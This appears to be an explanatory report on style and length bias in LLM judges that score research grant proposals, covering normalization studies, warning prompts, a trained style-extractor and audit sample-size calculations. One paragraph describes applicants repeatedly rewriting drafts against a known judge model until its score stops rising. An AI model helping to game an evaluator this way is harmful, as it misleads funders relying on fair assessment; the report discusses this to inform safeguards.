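A bias inherited from human reviewers would still be a bias, but a funder deciding whether to replace its reviewers should compare the judge with them, not with a perfect judge that ignores wording. If the judge had only copied the average reviewer's preferences, grand wording would sway it no more than it sways reviewers on average. But the effect would be the same for every application, whereas with human reviewers it would vary from one reviewer to another.

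### What happens when every reviewer makes the same error?

The argument about correlated errors follows from a simple model of scoring. Write a reviewer's score as

score = q + b_r w + e,

where q is the proposal's quality, w is 1 for grand wording and 0 for plain wording, b_r is reviewer r's response to grand wording, and e is random noise. Suppose three people review the grand version of the tomato proposal. One adds 0.9 points for the wording, one subtracts 0.3 and one doesn't react. The panel's average bias is 0.2. An LLM judge that adds 0.6 will still add about 0.6 after ten runs, because averaging removes e but leaves b_r unchanged.

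Adding reviewers moves a panel's bias closer to the average bias among all reviewers, which may not be zero. If most people in a field like grand wording, a larger panel will like it too. When reviewers agree as little as those in Yusuf's study, an applicant's success can also depend heavily on who happens to review the proposal.

The case against using a single model as the judge is stronger when several funders use the same one. If each of five funders would wrongly reject a sound, plainly worded proposal 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will reject it about one time in 400. If all five use the same model with the same prompt, that could happen almost 30% of the time. The 30% rate is invented, and human reviewers share some preferences, so their errors are not fully independent. Using five different models might also help less than expected, since models from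 several companies seem to share a preference for AI-written text when they act as judges.

Applicants could also exploit a shared judge more easily. If they know which model a funder uses and can run it themselves, they can score a draft, change the wording and repeat until the score stops rising, which they can't do with a human panel. Nobody appears to have measured how much either problem affects real funding decisions.

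## What reduces the bias?

No remedy has reliably stopped LLM judges from responding to wording. Researchers often rewrite all proposals in one style before judging, but they have rarely measured how this affects an LLM judge's scores. Warning the judge about style has had mixed results. A trained add-on made judges much better at recognizing good ideas, but did less to reduce the effect of style. A funder can at least measure its own judge's bias before using it, and about 50 rewritten proposals may be enough.

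### Rewriting every proposal in one style

Style normalization means rewriting all the texts in one common style before comparing them. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) used it to compare ideas from 49 language-processing researchers with ideas from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both sets of ideas followed the same template, with a title, problem, motivation, method, step-by-step experiments, test cases and a fallback plan. An LLM then edited every proposal to match the style of an example. Its prompt allowed it to change wording, punctuation and layout, but not to add, remove or change any other detail.

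Si checked each rewritten human proposal against the original to make sure it kept its content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human ideas from the AI ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In the main experiment, 79 researchers scored the AI ideas higher for novelty (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10). Those reviewers were people, so the result doesn't show how normalization affects an LLM judge.

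The prompt required some changes of substance. The LLM had to replace any version of Claude with Claude 3.5 and any version of LLaMA with LLaMA-3, which changed any plan to study an older model. It also had to delete numbered citations, though these can help a reviewer check whether an idea is new.

Other differences remained, including length. The AI ideas averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, and a rewriter that isn't allowed to remove details can't close much of that gap. An LLM judge may also notice clues that people miss. In the physics experiment by Liu and colleagues, the AI judges still recognized and preferred the AI plans after the human plans had been lightly corrected for grammar. A stricter check would ask the LLM judge to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each idea after normalization.

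### What a common style can't hide

Normalizing the grand tomato proposal would remove "landmark study" and the sentence about a warming planet. It would keep a sentence like "If any seedlings die, we will replace them", because a fallback is part of the plan. If judges favor AI-written plans partly because they cover every item in the rubric, normalizing will not remove that part of the preference.

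Rewriting proposals in a stricter format can reduce differences in structure and detail, but it may also change the plans. *LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to reduce each idea to four fields: main target, core breakthrough, innovative methods and experimental design. This is partly because LLM judges often favor ideas described in more detail. In this format, GPT-5 picked the paper with the better overall rating in 82% of 269 pairs. This shows that a strong model can judge such summaries, but not that the summaries improved its judgment. A field called "core breakthrough" may also lead the LLM to add a breakthrough that the proposal doesn't claim. For the tomato proposal, it might write "first evidence that watering time controls growth", which the applicant never claimed.

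*SGHA* (2026) avoids this problem by marking missing fields as "not provided". This is more faithful to the original, but it shows the judge which plans have no section on risks. A funder that uses a template has to accept either an advantage for plans that look complete or the risk of invented content.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (*ResearchStudio-Idea*, 2026) controlled length and structure more tightly when they compared their own idea generator with three other AI sources. Every idea had to have a motivation of 259 to 330 words and a method of 449 to 866 words, with equations and an explanation of each. This leaves little room for a judge to reward length, but a simple plan may need padding to meet the requirements. The tomato trial, for example, only compares two average weights, so equations would add nothing useful to its plan.

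Zhao and colleagues also deleted notes in which their generator marked a design choice as unsettled. They argue that keeping the notes would have penalized honesty, since no other source produced them. In a pilot on five topics, leaving the notes in lowered the generator by about one place in a ranking of four, putting it behind Claude Opus 4.8 working from a single prompt. This result fits the penalty for hedging in full papers, though five topics are very few. But an unsettled design choice is also a real gap in a plan. Deleting the notes hid information that a judge could reasonably use, and it favored the researchers' own system.

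*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase human and AI ideas in about 100 words each, without invented brand names or excessive jargon, before five people rated them. Summaries this short may work for short creative ideas, but they would leave out most of a research proposal's method.

### Does normalization change LLM judges' scores?

No published study appears to have had LLM judges score the same human and AI proposals before and after normalization and reported how the gap between their scores changed. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test, though it concerns only novelty. The researchers collected ICLR 2026 submissions that reviewers had clearly praised or criticized for their originality. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ideas in a single attempt, and assumed that none of these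 was novel enough for a top conference. Six judges then decided whether each idea was novel enough.

The judges saw the ideas either as abstracts or as short plans with two fields, purpose and mechanism. The table shows each judge's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts novel and unoriginal ideas equally and is 100 for a perfect judge. People wrote all the ideas used for the middle column. For the last column, AI wrote only the unoriginal ones.

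| Judge | Human ideas only: abstract / plan | Human and AI ideas: abstract / plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 / 61.5 | 69.1 / 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 / 71.9 | 78.4 / 78.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 / 78.4 | 88.9 / 88.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 / 76.6 | 75.0 / 76.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 / 58.2 | 64.5 / 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 / 63.5 | 70.5 / 62.4 |

Only three of the changes were statistically significant, and all three were drops in accuracy: both of GPT-5.2's changes, and GPT-5.4's change in the last column. The new format may have removed details that these judges needed, but it may also have removed a shortcut. In the last column, a judge could do well just by recognizing AI writing and calling it unoriginal, so lower accuracy there could mean that the judge relied less on style.

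The polishing test in the *LLM-REVal* study by Li and colleagues is indirect evidence that putting human and AI texts in a common style would narrow the gap between their scores.

Normalization can't correct errors that have nothing to do with style. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) examined 72 student math answers that an LLM judge had misgraded by at least two points. After the answers were rewritten in a standard format that kept their reasoning, 64 were still misgraded by at least two points, and only two received exactly the right grade. These small gains may be due to chance, since regrading the original answers would probably have corrected a few.

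### Warning the judge about style

Ji and colleagues tested several ways of making judges aware of style. The table shows their results for Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over the three literature settings. SBI measures how much scores change with style, so lower is better. SRR measures how often the better idea wins, and AWR measures the same when the weaker idea is worded persuasively, so higher is better for both.

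| What the judge receives | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text alone | 0.639 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| An instruction to consider the influence of style | 0.746 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| Notes on the text's style from a strong LLM | 1.279 | 0.497 | 1.000 |
| Notes from a trained extractor, basic training | 0.406 | 0.893 | 0.973 |
| Notes from a trained extractor, with an extra training stage | 0.380 | 0.890 | 0.953 |

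The instruction made Qwen3.5-4B worse on all three measures, but its effect on other judges was different. With Qwen3.5-27B, it raised the average SRR from 0.46 to 0.73 and the AWR from 0.57 to 0.77, while the SBI also rose, from 0.28 to 0.46. With DeepSeek-V3.2, all three measures fell slightly. Sternlicht and colleagues found a similar inconsistency when they removed a warning against giving credit for trivial advances. On the human-written ideas, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 10.0 points and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 6.7. A funder therefore can't assume an instruction that helped one model will help another.

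The strong LLM's notes produced a perfect AWR but doubled the SBI, which Ji and colleagues describe as overcorrection. The AWR is easy to maximize because the weaker idea in each pair always has the persuasive wording. A judge that automatically deducted two points for hype could score the stronger idea higher in every pair without assessing either idea. Its style bias would then run in the opposite direction and still count toward the SBI.

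### How the trained extractor works

SciStyleExtractor, the trained module in the table, is a small set of extra weights added to Qwen3.5-4B. It reads a proposal and any background papers and writes a note,

z = (t, δ, h),

where t is the type of style, δ is how far the text departs from neutral wording, and h is advice for the judge. For a wordy proposal, the advice might be not to reward elaboration. The judge then reads the note along with the proposal and gives its scores. Ji and colleagues don't retrain the judge itself.

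They trained the extractor on 2,000 pairs, with guidance from Qwen3.5-27B. In the basic training, it learned from examples of the desired output. The extra stage compares the judge's output after an ideal note with its output after the extractor's note, and minimizes

L = average of KL(P_T ‖ P_S),

where P_T and P_S are the probabilities of the judge's possible outputs after the ideal note and the extractor's note. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The extractor therefore learns to write notes that affect the judge as the ideal notes would. In the ablation, this stage lowered the SBI a little further but also slightly lowered the SRR and AWR.

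The extractor reduced style bias less for the other judges. Averaged over the four general-purpose judges, it lowered the SBI only from 0.566 to 0.501, while it raised the SRR from 0.504 to 0.759 and the AWR from 0.554 to 0.899. Excluding the erratic Llama-3.1-8B, the average SBI rose slightly, from 0.429 to 0.460, although the SRR still improved from 0.624 to 0.822 and the AWR from 0.700 to 0.884. For Qwen3.5-27B, the SBI nearly doubled, from 0.28 to 0.51, perhaps because that judge started to use a wider range of scores.

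Ji and colleagues also tested the extractor on the kinds of rewrites it had learned to detect. It may have learned how DeepSeek-V3 writes hype, and could miss the subtler hype of a professional grant writer or a style absent from the benchmark, such as heavy hedging. Its notes can also label a change as style or substance, which is part of the judge's job. If the extractor had learned to recognize how DeepSeek-V3 usually plants flaws, the SRR would rise without any better assessment of the science. A fairer test would use new styles and a different rewriter.

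The rankings also remained unstable. On average, a version's rank differed from the plain version's by 2.1 places when the judge received only the text, 2.6 with the instruction and 2.8 with the extractor. Some of that movement is desirable, because flawed versions should fall and enriched ones should rise. But versions that differed only in rhetoric or framing also moved, by 1.9 places on average.

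### Scoring separate parts

Another option is to split the proposal. The judge could score the tomato trial's feasibility from its method and schedule alone, without the sentence about feeding the planet. This stops grand framing in one section from influencing the score for another, though each section can still contain its own hype.

Reading section by section helped LLM reviewers find planted flaws in real grant applications, but Thorne and colleagues did not test whether it reduced style bias. Splitting a proposal can also hide problems that involve several sections, such as a budget that doesn't match the work. Experienced reviewers told Thorne and colleagues that a proposal loses credibility when its parts don't support one another. Thorne and colleagues therefore grouped related sections, so that the model saw the costs together with the core team and the facilities. Extracting only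 the plan does not fix leniency either, as Ho and colleagues showed.

### Correcting for length

If a judge favors long proposals, a funder could adjust the scores statistically:

adjusted score = score − b × (length − average length),

where b is the number of points the judge adds per extra word. Suppose b is 0.001. A proposal 500 words longer than average would then lose half a point, and one 500 words shorter would gain half a point.

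The length correction, b, is hard to estimate. A funder could estimate it from past proposals, but longer proposals may score higher because they contain more useful detail, and the correction would then remove deserved points. A better estimate would come from comparing the scores of two versions of the same proposal, one of which has added padding but no new detail.

One value of b may not suit every field. In the abstracts Kousha and Thelwall studied, longer ones scored higher in history and lower in clinical medicine. If those correlations reflect a length bias, a correction based on history would increase the bias in medicine. No study appears to have tested such a correction on LLM scores for research proposals. A strict word limit is simpler and leaves less to correct, though it doesn't make all proposals equally detailed.

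### Leaving the decision to people

Many funders, including the European Research Council, already keep LLMs out of proposal assessment. In 2023 the NIH barred its peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyze applications or write critiques, and the NSF barred its reviewers from uploading proposals to unapproved AI tools. Thorne and colleagues describe a double standard in such policies, which increasingly let applicants use AI for brainstorming, structuring and editing but prohibit reviewers from using it.

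They warn that this imbalance could lower the quality of reviews or delay decisions. At UKRI, competitive applications have nearly doubled since 2017, and the share funded has fallen from 36% to 19%.

Human decisions help only if people see the proposals that the judge may have scored unfairly. A panel at the end can't reconsider applications that an AI tool rejected before anyone read them, as in CRANE's cybersecurity call. It would be safer for people to read every proposal whose score is close enough to the cutoff that wording could have decided the outcome. If the cutoff is 6 and wording can shift a score by 0.6 points, that means every proposal from 5.4 to 6.6. People should also read a random sample of the proposals far below the cutoff, and give their own scores before they see the judge's.

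### How many proposals does an audit need?

Macharla Vasu and colleagues recommend testing LLM reviewers with rewrites that keep the content the same, to see whether wording affects their assessments. For example, a funder that wants to know whether its LLM judge rewards grand framing could take a sample of past proposals and have an LLM from a different model family write a neutral paraphrase and a grand version of each. It would then subtract the judge's score for the neutral version from its score for the grand one, and average the differences across proposals.

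The rewriter needs strict rules, and *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) provides a useful model. Its rewriter must keep every number, equation, citation and heading, and may not turn an aim into an achievement. It must also keep every hedge and every word such as "novel" or "first". An audit of grand framing can use these rules unchanged, but an audit of novelty claims would have to relax the rule about hedges and words such as "novel". People should still check the rewrites.

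The number of pairs depends on how small a shift the funder wants to detect and how much the differences vary:

n = ((z₁ + z₂) × s / d)²,

where d is the smallest shift that matters and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. z₁ is 1.96 if the funder accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 if it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. For a shift of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 0.7,

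n = (2.80 × 0.7 / 0.3)² ≈ 42.7,

or 43 pairs. A small correction for estimating s from the same sample raises this to 45. If the funder has to discard one rewrite in eight, the failure rate for the most heavily hyped versions in SciStyleBench, it should prepare about 52 pairs.

The table shows how the requirement changes, without the small correction.

| Situation | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Shift of 0.3, standard deviation of 0.7 | 43 |
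| The same, with a 90% chance of detection | 58 |
| The same as the first row, but testing five styles and keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% | 64 for each style |
| Shift of 0.15 instead of 0.3 | 171 |
| Shift of 0.3, with a judge as noisy as Gemini 3.5 Flash | About 270 |

The value of 0.7 is optimistic, because it covers only the judge's random noise and assumes that grand wording has exactly the same effect on every proposal. If the effect itself varies with a standard deviation of τ, and the judge scores each version k times with a standard deviation of σ, then

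s² = τ² + 2σ²/k.

With σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.4, scoring each version once requires 58 pairs and 116 scores, while scoring each version ten times requires 19 pairs and 380 scores. Using more proposals is therefore better if scoring is the main cost, and repeated scoring is better if the main cost is having people check the rewrites. A pilot with about 20 pairs would give the funder a rough estimate of s for its own judge.

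Suppose the audit uses 45 pairs and finds an average difference of 0.40 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.61, so the judge scores grand framing higher. If the average were 0.05, the interval would run from −0.16 to 0.26, and the funder could rule out a shift of 0.3 in either direction. An average of 0.15 would be inconclusive, because its interval, from −0.06 to 0.36, includes both zero and 0.3, and the funder would need more pairs.

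The audit should also include a flawed version of each proposal as a control. The result applies only to the model, prompt and type of proposal tested, so a new model or a rewritten prompt requires a new audit.
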